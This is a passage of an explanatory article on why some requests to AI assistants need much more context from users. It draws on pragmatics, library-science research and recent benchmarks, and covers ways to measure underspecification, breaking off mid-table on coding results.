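# Why some requests to AI assistants need far more context from the user than others

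## What it means for a request to leave things unsaid

An AI assistant is a program that runs on a large language model and answers requests in ordinary language. Few requests contain everything that a good answer depends on. Sometimes one line from the user is enough to get useful work back, and sometimes the user has to add several paragraphs about their situation before the answer is any good to them. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have each described part of the reason. Five short requests illustrate the range:

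- "Fix the failing test in our date parser." A date parser is a piece of code that turns text such as "3 May" into a date a computer can calculate with, and a test runs such code and compares the result with the expected one. A good answer depends on the code itself, on the error that the test produces and on which date formats the team wants to accept.
- "Write a short speech for my sister's wedding." The names, the history the siblings share and the tone the family would welcome are all absent.
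- "Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" The answer turns on the illnesses the person already has, the other medicines they take and what is causing the pain.
- "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" That depends on where the home is, what the lease provides and what reason the landlord gave.
- "Did the price change hurt sales?" Nobody can tell without the sales records, the date of the change and some idea of what else happened around that time.

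Missing context is any information that affects the answer but is not in the request, which excludes a great deal of what people leave unsaid. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete test questions into single pieces of information. In one example, the first piece is only the question of how long it will be before a boy named Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The remaining pieces are that he is preparing to fight his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The sister doesn't affect the answer, but the three numbers do. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. Someone who isn't told about the melting will calculate three hours and see nothing wrong with the calculation. In that case, "no melting" is a default, the value an assistant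 assumes for something the user did not state.

### Underspecified and ambiguous requests

An underspecified request has a clear task but omits information that a good answer depends on, whereas an ambiguous request can be read in more than one way. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) places the difference in two stages of solving a problem. The solver first turns the words into a problem with known quantities, unknown quantities and a target, and then works out the target. Ambiguity arises in the first stage, when the same words yield several different problems, and underspecification arises in the second, when the problem is clear but a value is missing. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The equation is y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1, so the solver can't work out y without being given x₀.

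The ibuprofen request is underspecified in this sense. The question is clear, but the reader lacks facts about the person asking. "Did the price change hurt sales?" is ambiguous as well as incomplete, because "sales" can mean the number of items sold or the money they brought in. Suppose a shop raises a price from $10 to $12 and its sales fall from 1,000 items to 900. The number sold has dropped by a tenth, but revenue has risen from $10,000 to $10,800. The two meanings lead to opposite answers from the same records, so more data would not help, and only the user can say which meaning they intended.

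A single sentence often has both kinds of gap. The philosopher Paul Grice (1975) gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice" in *Logic and Conversation*. The sentence is ambiguous, because a listener who knows English but not the circumstances cannot tell whether the man has a bad habit or has caught part of his body in a tool. The listener also lacks two facts, who the man is and when the remark was true.

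Many linguists treat ambiguity as one kind of underspecification, reasoning that some further information would always pick out the right reading. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) follows this usage. Its collection of sentences includes both "Don't spend too much", which has one reading but leaves out what the listener should not spend, and "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope", which has two readings. For requests to an assistant, it is more useful to keep the terms apart because the remedies differ. Users can normally clear up an ambiguous request at once by saying what they meant, but to complete an underspecified one they need to supply facts, which they may have to look up in a lease or on a medicine packet.

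Ambiguities and missing facts may also differ in how easily anyone notices them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, argue that an ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are in the wording, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace. Users seldom know what information the model lacks, and the model can fill in values without asking and then answer confidently. The claim about ambiguity probably holds better for a careful human reader than for a language model. Wildenburg and colleagues tested models up to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, and found that the models interpreted both incomplete and ambiguous sentences much as they interpreted the fully specified versions, with little sign of uncertainty. Those models are small and several generations old, so the result is evidence that default readings happen, but it doesn't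 measure how often they happen in current assistants.

### Why people leave things out

People ordinarily leave things out when they talk. Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, with each contributing what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. His two maxims of quantity are that speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Grice had doubts about the second, since extra information might merely waste time, but he added that it could also mislead a hearer into looking for a point in it.

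Grice's best-known illustration has a driver standing beside a stalled car. The driver tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol," and the passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by does not say that the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, but the driver infers it, because the remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought otherwise. According to Grice, a hearer draws such a conclusion from the meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context and background knowledge. He adds that all of this must be available to both people, and that both must know or assume that it is. When somebody asks for a fix to "our date parser", a colleague at the next desk meets this condition, but a stranger who reads the same words in an email does not.

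Another part of the explanation is that people try to save effort. The linguist George Zipf, in work that culminated in *Human behavior and the principle of least effort* (1949), saw language as a compromise between the speaker's wish to save effort and the listener's. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, explain his reasoning with an extreme case. A speaker who cared only about their own effort would use one syllable, "ba", for every meaning, while a listener who cared only about theirs would want a separate expression for each meaning, so they would never have to infer anything. Real languages fall in between. Piantadosi and colleagues also note a weakness in this account that earlier critics identified. A speaker who says only "ba" will cause confusion and then have to work to clear it up, so total vagueness doesn't minimize effort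 even for a selfish speaker.

Their own argument does without the two lazy parties. Write M for the meaning a speaker intends and C for the context. The listener's uncertainty about M, before taking the context into account, is the entropy

H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m),

where P(m) is the probability that the speaker intends the meaning m. Entropy comes in bits, and two equally likely meanings make one bit. Once the listener knows the context, the average uncertainty that remains is H[M|C], and whenever the context carries any information about the meaning, H[M] > H[M|C]. Efficient speakers transmit only the smaller quantity. Suppose that a company's code contains four date parsers and that a request could equally well concern any of them. A stranger faces two bits of uncertainty. A colleague who can see one parser open on the screen faces none, and for that colleague the words "our date parser"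 are complete.

In their proof, Piantadosi and colleagues explicitly assume that speaker and listener share much the same model of language and the world and are equally able to use the context. A listener who lacks the context can't decode a short message that would be efficient between colleagues. The proof also covers only what the speaker means to convey, which is just part of what requests leave out. For example, someone asking about ibuprofen may leave out another medicine they take because they don't know it matters, rather than to save words.

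In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define common ground as the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions of the people in a conversation. People add to it as they talk, by checking that each remark has been understood well enough for current purposes. Clark and Brennan argue that the two parties try to minimize their joint effort, and reject the idea that speakers try to produce flawless remarks with the least effort of their own. People talk under time pressure, make mistakes, and sometimes don't know enough about the listener to choose the right words. One speaker, who had to identify an abstract figure for a partner, called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the partner to object. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) say that the speaker usually offers a simple phrase, and the pair repair,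 expand or replace it only if they need to.

A short request to an assistant makes sense as an opening move of this kind, but it goes wrong when the assistant treats it as the whole message. In the experiments of Laban and colleagues, 15 models averaged about 90% when they received all the information at once and about 65% when it arrived one piece per turn. The researchers attributed the drop partly to models that assumed unstated details early, offered a finished solution too soon, and then relied on it after the real facts had arrived. A language model played the user in these conversations. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop may have changed, but the mechanism is what Clark's account would predict for a listener who skips the repair stage.

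Grice also noted that people often give information as they give money, without knowing what use the recipient will make of it, so even a well-meaning speaker may be unable to identify in advance the questions the recipient needs answered. These omissions can mislead, because listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If someone says that a man is meeting "a woman" this evening, the hearer concludes that she is not his wife, because the speaker would have been expected to say so if she were. An assistant could likewise take a user's silence about other medicines as a sign that there are none, but that conclusion is safe only if the user knew that other medicines were worth mentioning.

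### Specification need

The gaps in a request are therefore a poor guide to what the user has to add. Specification need is what the user must still supply for a good answer once the assistant has correctly inferred or looked up what it can. One can find it by listing everything the answer depends on and removing what the request states, what the assistant can work out from the wording and general knowledge, and what it can find in files, records or published sources.

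An assistant's inference reduces the context a user needs to give only if the inference is correct. If an assistant assumes that anyone asking about ibuprofen is an adult, a 40-year-old doesn't need to state their age, but a 14-year-old still does, and the assumption hides that need.

The acceptable set for a request is all the answers that the user would accept as good. A missing fact adds to the context a request needs only if its possible values lead to different acceptable sets. The request for a wedding speech leaves out the colour of the flowers and the bride's name, but most guests would notice a mistake only in the name.

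How much the user needs to supply also depends on what the assistant can access. "Fix the failing test in our date parser" omits the programming language, the location of the files, the text of the test, the error message and hundreds of lines of code. An assistant with access to the team's files can read all of that and run the test itself, so the user may have to make only one decision, about date formats, or none. If the user sends the same request in a chat with no files attached, they also need to supply the code. The ibuprofen request omits far less, but a single unmentioned illness can turn a correct "yes" into a harmful one, and the assistant can't look it up unless it can see the person's medical record.

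Medical test questions give a rough idea of how much a model can infer without further context. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, three sets of multiple-choice clinical cases. When the model had only the initial information about the patient and could not ask questions, it chose the right option in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the set. With the full information, it did so in 86% to 91%. The model could therefore do without the missing details in most cases, but having them raised its accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points, depending on the set. The lower scores overstate how well the model would do with a real patient's message, which doesn't come with a list of options to narrow the possible answers and allow lucky guesses. Users also can't tell from these averages whether a missing detail would decide the answer in their own case. Researchers have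 built more exact measures that count the missing facts or estimate how much learning each one would help.

Four explanations could account for why some kinds of request need so much more context from the user than others. Verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably someone can show that an existing answer is right or wrong, may reduce the need for context, because an assistant that can check its own work can try again without asking the user. Convention may also reduce it, where a profession's shared practices let both sides leave something unsaid because each expects the other to fill it in the same way. The need may rise the more acceptable answers vary, for example when a speech that delights one family would embarrass another and the request doesn't indicate which family it is for. Or the need may depend mostly on case facts, the facts about the user's particular situation, such as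 a diagnosis or the date on a contract, which often only the user can provide.

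## The kinds of context a request can lack

A diagnosis and a taste in jokes can both be missing from a request, but an assistant can't obtain them in the same way. The diagnosis may already be in a medical record, whereas someone preparing a wedding speech may not know which jokes suit the day until they have read a few. Seven kinds of missing context cover most of what the five example requests leave out:

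- Case facts include the person's illnesses and other medicines in the ibuprofen request and the landlord's reason in the deposit request.
- Purpose and audience are what the user wants the answer for and who will read or hear it. A shop owner who is deciding whether to reverse a price rise needs a different analysis from one who is preparing a chart for the bank.
- Preferences are the tastes and priorities that make one sound answer better than another for this user. One family would enjoy a speech that teases the bride, and another would rather have a sentimental one.
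- Constraints are limits that an answer has to respect however good it is otherwise. The speech may have to end within three minutes, and the fix to the date parser may have to leave other programs that rely on it working.
- The rules or place that apply are the laws, standards and local customs that govern the case. The deposit request depends on where the home is, and a date parser has to read "03/05/2026" as 3 May in Britain and as 5 March in the United States.
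- Precise terms are words that pick out a single meaning, as "sales" does not.
- Surrounding materials are the files, data and code that the task concerns, such as the parser and its tests, the lease or the sales records.

Some information fits two of these descriptions. A lease is surrounding material, and the date on it is a case fact. A user can type the date in a few seconds, but an assistant that needs the lease's exact wording needs the document. Preferences and constraints also overlap, and one way to separate them is to ask whether the user would reject an otherwise excellent answer for missing the one in question. A speaker with a three-minute slot can't use a ten-minute speech, however good it is, but someone who would have liked one more joke can still use a speech without it.

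Imprecise terms make a request ambiguous, while the other six gaps make it underspecified. Knowing the purpose often helps with both problems. If the shop owner says they want to know whether the new price will cover the rent, an assistant can work out that "sales" means money and that costs matter too.

### How published classifications compare

Librarians were identifying the context missing from requests long before AI assistants existed. For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Taylor interviewed special librarians and information specialists, who typically serve companies and research organisations. From the taped interviews, he identified five things they try to establish: the subject, the objective behind the enquiry, the person's background, how the question fits the way the library's files are organised, and what sort of answer the person expects or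 would accept. Most of them considered the objective critical because, Taylor explains, people often can't define what they want but can discuss why they need it. His list is based on professional experience, since no quantitative data on these conversations existed, and he chose librarians whose clients were highly motivated.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) use a shorter list for programming requests. They took 750 problems with complete descriptions and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write three defective versions of each. One version lacked the goal, another lacked premises such as the order in which to sort a list, and the third replaced an exact term with a vague one. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote correct code for 89% of clarified problems but only 9% of defective ones. It did worst on vague terms, with about 7% correct compared with about 10% for each of the other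 types. Those percentages match 11, 16 and 17 solved problems out of 164, the size of one of the source collections, so the gap between vague terms and the other types is probably only five or six problems. The overall drop is large partly because reviewers checked that nobody could solve the defective versions without making assumptions.

When the models could ask questions, most of them also took longest to clarify vague terms. This counts against the suggestion by Huang and colleagues that ambiguities are easier to notice than missing facts. Words such as "fast" and "clean up" look complete, and a model may not recognise that they need defining. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) distinguishes words with several meanings from expressions whose general meaning is clear but whose interpretation depends on a perspective or level of detail. In the sales request, "hurt" is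 an expression of the second kind. It could mean that sales fell below last month's level or below what they would have been at the old price, and an analyst would need a different comparison to check each.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader survey, covering 3,580 queries drawn at random from five collections that developers use to compare language models. About 70% came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors judge answers from competing models. The researchers developed a set of labels by examining queries, and GPT-4o then applied them. A query could get more than one label. GPT-4o labelled 76% of the queries open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete, 2% ambiguous and 27% closed-ended, like "What is the capital of France?"

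A query can count toward the 76% without lacking necessary context. "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" is open-ended because many detailed answers are possible, but a reader might be happy with most competent summaries. The incomplete label is a closer measure of missing context, because it applies to queries without information essential for a response. The paper's example is "What is the best team in the league?", which nobody can answer without knowing the league. The query is also subjective, because people disagree about what makes a team the best.

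Malaviya and colleagues next used three models to classify whether each query needed more context and to write follow-up questions to obtain it. All three models classified 1,881 queries, or 53%, as needing more context. Those queries had an average of nine follow-up questions each. In a check of 154 sampled queries, 251 people considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

To test whether the missing information mattered, the team asked people and models to choose between two answers to the same query. Some judges also saw invented context, such as that the person asking whether coffee is good for them had high blood pressure. With context, judges agreed with each other more often, by about 3 to 5 percentage points among people and 3 to 10 among models, and the ranking of some pairs of models reversed. Missing context can therefore change which answer is better, but because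 the context was invented, these results don't show how often that happens with real users.

Answers written without context also seemed to suit Western and wealthier users best, although human and model judges agreed only weakly to moderately on this. If the pattern is real, users whom these default answers don't suit need to give more context.

| Kind of context | Taylor | Malaviya and colleagues | Li and colleagues (ClarEval) |
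|---|---|---|---|
| Case facts | Personal background | User attributes such as age and profession; some incomplete queries | Missing premises, in part |
| Purpose and audience | Objective and motivation | Intent; intended audience | Missing goal, loosely |
| Preferences | Anticipated or acceptable answers | Style, tone and level of detail; many subjective and open-ended queries | No equivalent |
| Constraints | Anticipated or acceptable answers, in part | Length and format, where these are fixed | Missing premises |
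| Rules or place | No equivalent | Geographical location | No equivalent |
| Precise terms | Subject | Clarification of meaning; ambiguous queries | Ambiguous terminology |
| Surrounding materials | No equivalent | No equivalent | No equivalent |

ClarEval's missing-goal category only loosely matches purpose. A programmer who doesn't say what a function should do has left out the task itself, but a shop owner can ask a question about sales without saying why they want to know. None of these lists includes the user's own files, but *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes missing inputs alongside goals, constraints and context in longer workplace tasks. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that researchers' first queries mainly lacked scope, terminology and preferences.

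### Who holds the missing information

An assistant that knows what kind of information is missing still has to work out where to get it. For the person with back pain, the case facts include their age, the blood thinner they take and the cause of the pain. They would give their age if asked, but they might not think to mention the blood thinner, even though taking ibuprofen with it can cause bleeding. Perhaps nobody knows the cause yet.

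A direct question is enough when users know the answer and would give it. One short reply can supply the bride's name, the country a rented home is in or the meaning of "sales". When users know something but don't realise it matters, a general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" gives them no reason to mention it. The assistant has to ask about the specific fact, such as whether they take medicine to prevent blood clots. It can do so only if it already knows which facts affect the answer.

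Software developers have the same difficulty with the people they build systems for. Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, studied it at DNV, a company that certifies ships and was replacing the software its surveyors use. The researchers classified information by whether the developers knew it and whether the surveyors knew it. The developers had already held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and run regular tests with them. The researchers then watched surveyors at work for more than 80 hours and found things that had not come up in the workshop or tests. Surveyors preferred to discuss problems with colleagues by phone and ignored a chat function built for this. They also simplified their work when they described it. This is one company's experience, but it shows why seeing a user's situation can be more informative than asking about it.

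When the missing information is in a file, reading the file is the best way to get it. A programmer who reports that a test "gives a date error" has left out the line number and the value that caused it, and a tenant may misremember what the lease allows. An assistant that can't open the file should ask the user to paste the relevant part, because a summary could have the same gaps and mistakes.

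Asking the user more questions doesn't help when nobody has the information. Huang and colleagues point out that filling a gap may require a medical test or a clinical study. The shop's records may show that sales fell after the price change without showing that the new price caused the drop. To find that out, the owner might compare the shop with a similar one that kept the old price. Until then, an assistant can explain what the records support. Pressing the owner for a cause would only produce a guess, which the assistant might later treat as fact.

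### When users cannot say what they need

Users may also be unable to answer because they haven't worked out what they want. Taylor described four levels of need. At first, a person may feel only a vague dissatisfaction. They then form a rambling idea of the problem, and later can state it clearly. Finally, they recast it to suit what they think the library can provide, which Taylor called the compromised question. People usually ask this question first unless they know the librarian well. In one case, an enquiry about whether a certain place existed turned into a search for information on rat repellents. Asking about the person's objective is very useful because it helps a skilled librarian work backwards from the question to the need.

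Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) argue in *ASK for Information Retrieval* that this difficulty is normal. They wrote that people look for information because they recognise an anomaly in their knowledge, meaning a gap or inconsistency that stops them from solving a problem, and that they generally can't specify what would resolve it. Search systems of the time returned the documents most similar to the user's request. Belkin and colleagues objected that documents reflect what their authors know, while a request reflects what the user doesn't know, so there is little reason to expect a good match. In their design study, they judged that this kind of matching suited only 2 of 35 people. They proposed that users instead describe the problem and then refine the search over several exchanges. For example, someone in a dispute over a deposit can usually explain what happened without knowing which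 legal rule applies.

Describing a problem helps less when users haven't worked out their own taste. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give the example of a person who wants a personal essay with a "unique" tone but doesn't know what kind when asked. They find one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and only after several more exchanges realise they want an essay that reveals something personal but shows little emotion. Kim and colleagues therefore train models to offer options while a user's wishes are unclear and to refine the work once those wishes become specific.

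The researchers also instructed two untrained models to help simulated users discover what they wanted. Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked clarifying questions, and its score for uncovering hidden wishes fell from 45.6% to 40.0% on a drawing task. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options instead, and its score rose from 35.2% to 39.0% on creative writing. These results partly reflect how the researchers built the simulated users, who could not express a wish until the conversation had brought it up. The 75 real people in the study were more satisfied and finished writing tasks sooner with the trained model.

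*Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, a position paper by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026), describes what can go wrong when an assistant doesn't allow for undecided users. It defines a Fantasia interaction as one in which a system commits to a concrete interpretation of a prompt that may be only an early sign of what the user wants. The name comes from the 1940 film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and it floods the room. The paper attributes the problem partly to users, who prefer quick results to planning, misjudge what an assistant can do and find some of their wishes hard to put into words, and partly to developers, who train models to satisfy the request as written.

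Jo and colleagues describe three kinds of harm. A system may finish the work before users know what they want, leaving them to repair it. It may give them an answer that feels helpful but doesn't serve their longer-term interests, such as productivity tips for someone with burnout who asks for them. And an early draft may keep later versions close to it even when a different approach would be better. Clarifying questions don't reliably prevent these harms, because they usually assume that the user has a settled goal and has failed to express it. The paper supports this with earlier research and illustrative conversations, and doesn't measure how often such interactions occur.

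The advice to show users drafts carries a risk, because a draft can anchor them to an early suggestion. A single polished wedding speech could fix the tone before the speaker has considered any other. Two or three short openings in different tones, such as funny and tender, would probably carry less risk and still give the speaker something to react to. The higher satisfaction in the study by Kim and colleagues doesn't rule out anchoring, because people can be pleased with a result that an early suggestion has steered.

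### How people brief colleagues and AI systems

Taylor's compromised question depends on what a person believes the library can deliver, and people's beliefs about AI affect their requests in a similar way. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to plan a project lasting several months and write two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system, with 20 minutes for each. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175.

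The briefs for humans set a goal but left the method open, whereas the briefs for AI were more prescriptive. Every participant specified the AI's output in detail, for example by asking for a score from 0 to 100 for the novelty of a research idea. Half told the AI which sources to use. One participant planning a home renovation listed San Francisco's building and planning departments, historical records of the neighbourhood and social media posts. Many participants also set rules for when the AI should stop and consult them, partly because they expected it to continue in the wrong direction.

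Much of the added material consisted of preferences, constraints and pointers to surrounding materials that participants expected a colleague to work out. One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that was hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise the project needed a simple one. The check-ins instead let users postpone decisions until they had some work to look at.

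The results show how much context the participants thought an AI needed, not how much it needs, because the study didn't test their briefs on one. All 16 were experienced AI users from the researchers' own institution. The difference in length is also partly due to participants keeping the human briefs short to save their colleagues' time. One said they wouldn't give a person 5,000 files but had no such concern about an AI.

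### Which kinds dominate in each domain

The marks in the table below are based on reasoning, not measurement. They apply to requests typed into a chat with nothing attached, and "main" indicates the kind of context that usually affects the quality of the answer most. In law, the place almost always matters, but users can give it in a word or two, while the facts of a dispute may take several paragraphs. A wedding speech needs more case facts than most creative writing because the guests know the couple. The last row shows how the main kind changes in coding and data analysis once the assistant can read the user's files.

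| Kind of context | Coding | Creative writing | Medicine | Law | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case facts | Sometimes | Often | Main | Main | Sometimes |
| Purpose and audience | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| Preferences | Sometimes | Main | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Constraints | Often | Often | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Rules or place | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Rarely |
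| Precise terms | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| Surrounding materials | Main | Rarely | Often | Often | Main |
| Main kind once the assistant can read the user's files | Constraints | Preferences | Case facts | Case facts | Precise terms |

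## Ways to measure how underspecified a request is

Researchers have used four methods to measure how much information a request lacks. They count the missing facts, check how much an assistant's answers to the same request differ, compare the quality of answers with and without the missing information, or estimate how much asking the user a question would improve the result. People can also rate how vague a request is, as programmers have done for bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the rater has to notice what is missing.

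### Counting missing facts

The most direct measure is the number of facts that would settle the answer. Huang and colleagues define it by treating a request as a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of some unknowns, the values each can take and the rules that connect them. One of the unknowns is the target, meaning the answer the user wants. A set of other unknowns is sufficient if learning their values would leave only one possible answer, whatever those values turned out to be. A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set with as few members as possible, and its size is k:

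k = min { |S| : S is sufficient },

where |S| is the number of facts in the set S. A request that already contains enough information has k = 0.

In the deposit request, suppose the local rule lets a landlord keep the money only if the tenant caused damage beyond ordinary wear, the landlord sent a list of deductions before a deadline, and the landlord registered the deposit with an approved scheme. (This rule is made up, but many real ones have similar parts.) Two of these facts aren't always enough, because if the tenant confirms the damage and the list, the answer still depends on the registration. All three always settle the answer, so k = 3. If the tenant had mentioned that the landlord never sent the list, k would have been 0.

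Because a sufficient set has to work for every possible combination of replies, k describes the worst case. If the tenant's first reply is that there was no damage, the assistant needs no more facts. Suppose that each fact is equally likely to be true or false and that the assistant stops asking once it knows the answer. It always asks one question, asks a second half of the time and asks a third a quarter of the time, for an average of 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 questions.

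Huang and colleagues used the definition to build MT-InfoSeek, a suite of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. About two-thirds are school mathematics. Many problems have several possible hidden answers, and testing these separately gave 9,006 tasks. In the first four domains, the researchers hid up to four facts from a complete problem, and the models could ask for one fact at a time. The medical problems follow decision trees from clinical guidelines and textbooks. The general knowledge part is the game Twenty Questions, in which the model writes its own questions to identify a hidden object.

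Models generally did worse as more facts were missing. GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) reached the right conclusion in 79% of the medical tasks with one missing fact and 70% of those with four. In the logic problems, which consist of rules about an imaginary woman called Alice, the researchers also asked models how many facts were missing. The models almost always recognised that something was missing, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. The options ran from 0 to 4, so the models could err equally far in either direction.

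A model that is bad at counting missing facts can still gather enough information if it keeps asking questions. GPT-5 gave the right count for only about a quarter of the logic problems with three missing facts, but when it could ask questions, it gathered enough information in 95.5% of tasks at that level. It asked 4.7 questions on average, and in about four-fifths of the conversations it kept asking after it had what it needed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash asked 2.8 questions on average, fewer than the three facts it might need, and gathered enough information in only about 40% of tasks. The test was hard because the program that answered the questions chose truthful replies that revealed as little as possible.

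The same k can be much harder to deal with in one domain than in another, because k measures how much information is missing, not how hard it is to recognise. GPT-5-mini gathered enough information in at least 99.8% of the mathematics tasks at every level from k = 1 to k = 4, but in logic its rate fell from 98% at k = 1 to 86% at k = 3. The mathematics problems came as equations that name each quantity in the calculation, so a model can read off what it lacks. In logic, it has to work backwards through dozens of rules to find out which facts matter.

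MT-InfoSeek extends *QuestBench*, in which Li and colleagues formalised the case of k = 1. The request about Janet's eggs is an example, since the only missing fact is the number she started with. Models in *QuestBench* chose which question to ask from a list. The leading models of early 2025 chose correctly in over 80% of mathematics problems but fewer than half of the logic and planning problems, and they often failed on problems they could solve when nothing was missing. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues also pointed out that a problem with more missing facts becomes a k = 1 problem once the assistant has asked all but one of the necessary questions. A model that can't identify a single missing fact is therefore unlikely to do better when several are missing.

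The count treats all facts as equally easy to supply, a simplification that Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A bride's name and the result of a blood test each add one to k, although the name takes a second to type and the test may take a week. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the facts. If the assistant asks the tenant whether the landlord followed the deposit rules, this one question covers both the list and the registration. k then falls from 3 to 2, although the tenant still has to check both before replying.

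Some requests have no k. Twenty Questions has none, because nobody can list in advance every question a player might ask. A wedding speech has the same problem, and there is also no rule that leads from a set of facts about the couple to a single right speech.

### Spread of sampled answers

A second measure requires no list of facts. Someone gives the same request to an assistant several times, in separate conversations, and looks at how much the answers differ. If the request leaves room for several readings, the assistant might choose one reading on one occasion and a different one on the next. Entropy, which can measure a listener's uncertainty about what a speaker means, can also measure the spread of these answers:

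H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that fall into group i.

Suppose an assistant has the shop's records and answers "Did the price change hurt sales?" ten times. Five answers are no, because revenue rose. Three are yes, because the shop sold fewer items, and two are that the records aren't enough to tell. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or about 1.49 bits. If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be 0 bits, and if they were split evenly between three groups, it would be about 1.58.

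Calculating this requires first deciding which answers count as the same. A practical test for code is to run the programs on the same inputs and group those that produce the same outputs. Several research teams have used such groups to detect underspecified programming requests, assuming that a gap in the request will make the programs behave differently.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested that assumption on three models from 2025. They used three altered versions of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One version made each of 378 task descriptions ambiguous, another left out requirements, and the third added contradictions. Each model wrote ten programs for each description. All ten behaved identically for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the exercises, depending on the model and the type of defect. Even with 25 programs, all of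 them behaved identically for 23.8% to 61.6% of the exercises.

For example, one of the original MBPP exercises asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text, without defining "maximum" for such a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, whole or decimal. The exercise's tests show that its author wanted the largest whole number. The samples agreed because the model had a strong default, even though the request left the choice open.

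Agreement among samples does no harm when the default is what the user wanted. Richter and Papadakis call this benign collapse, and they call it detrimental collapse when the samples all agree on a wrong program. Detrimental collapse affected between 23% and 55% of the altered exercises, compared with slightly over 10% of the originals. In the other cases of agreement, the collapse was benign and the user would have had nothing to add. Entropy can't distinguish the two outcomes because it is zero in both.

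Some of the agreement is also due to small samples. If an assistant adopts a different reading one time in ten, ten samples will all miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and twenty-five will all miss it about 7% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculated that it would take 300 samples to be 95% confident that any reading not yet seen occurs less than 1% of the time. They estimated that taking 300 samples for each of the 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, whereas one sample of each costs about $1.30.

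An assistant that relies on this measure to decide when to ask will miss many of the cases that matter. Richter and Papadakis tried such a method with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, while another language model played the user. The assistant asked a clarifying question only if its sampled programs behaved differently. Its share of correct programs on the ambiguous exercises rose from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% on the original descriptions. In 23% of the exercises, it returned a wrong program without asking anything. Its questions were about differences between its own programs, so if every program shared a basic misunderstanding, it might ask the user about a minor detail instead.

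Variation among a model's answers is some evidence that a request is underspecified. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs for the altered descriptions differed from each other almost three times as much as its programs for the originals. But answers can also vary when nothing important is missing. A model may get a difficult but fully specified problem wrong in several ways, and ten drafts of a wedding speech will differ even if the family would be happy with any of them.

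Richter and Papadakis conclude that inconsistency reflects a model's uncertainty, and that a gap in the request is only one possible cause of that uncertainty. Their results support this. They raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0.2 to 1.0, and detrimental collapse on the original MBPP exercises fell from 15.1% to 10.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. The requests had not changed, so a measure of the requests alone should have stayed the same.

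### Loss of quality when information is removed

A third approach starts from a complete request. Researchers remove some of its information, have a model answer both versions, and subtract one score from the other:

Change in quality = score of the answer to the stripped request − score of the answer to the full request.

Graders have to judge both answers, with and without the missing context, against the full request. Suppose the full request for a date parser says that the users are British and that the team has 20 tests. Given this information, an assistant writes a parser that passes 19 tests, or 95%. Without it, the assistant assumes American dates and passes 12, or 60%. Removing the information therefore changes the score by 60 − 95 = −35 percentage points. If the graders had judged the second parser only against the stripped request, they would have had no reason to mark the American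 dates wrong, and the results would not have included this loss.

Richter and Papadakis report scores of this kind for their altered exercises. They also used vaguer versions, made by other researchers, of two other collections of programming problems. HumanEval contains short functions to complete, and LiveCodeBench contains harder problems from programming competitions. The table gives the share of problems Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved in a single attempt.

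| Collection and change | Altered request | Original request | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 44.0% | 79.7% | −35.7 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 39.1% | 79.7% | −40.6 |
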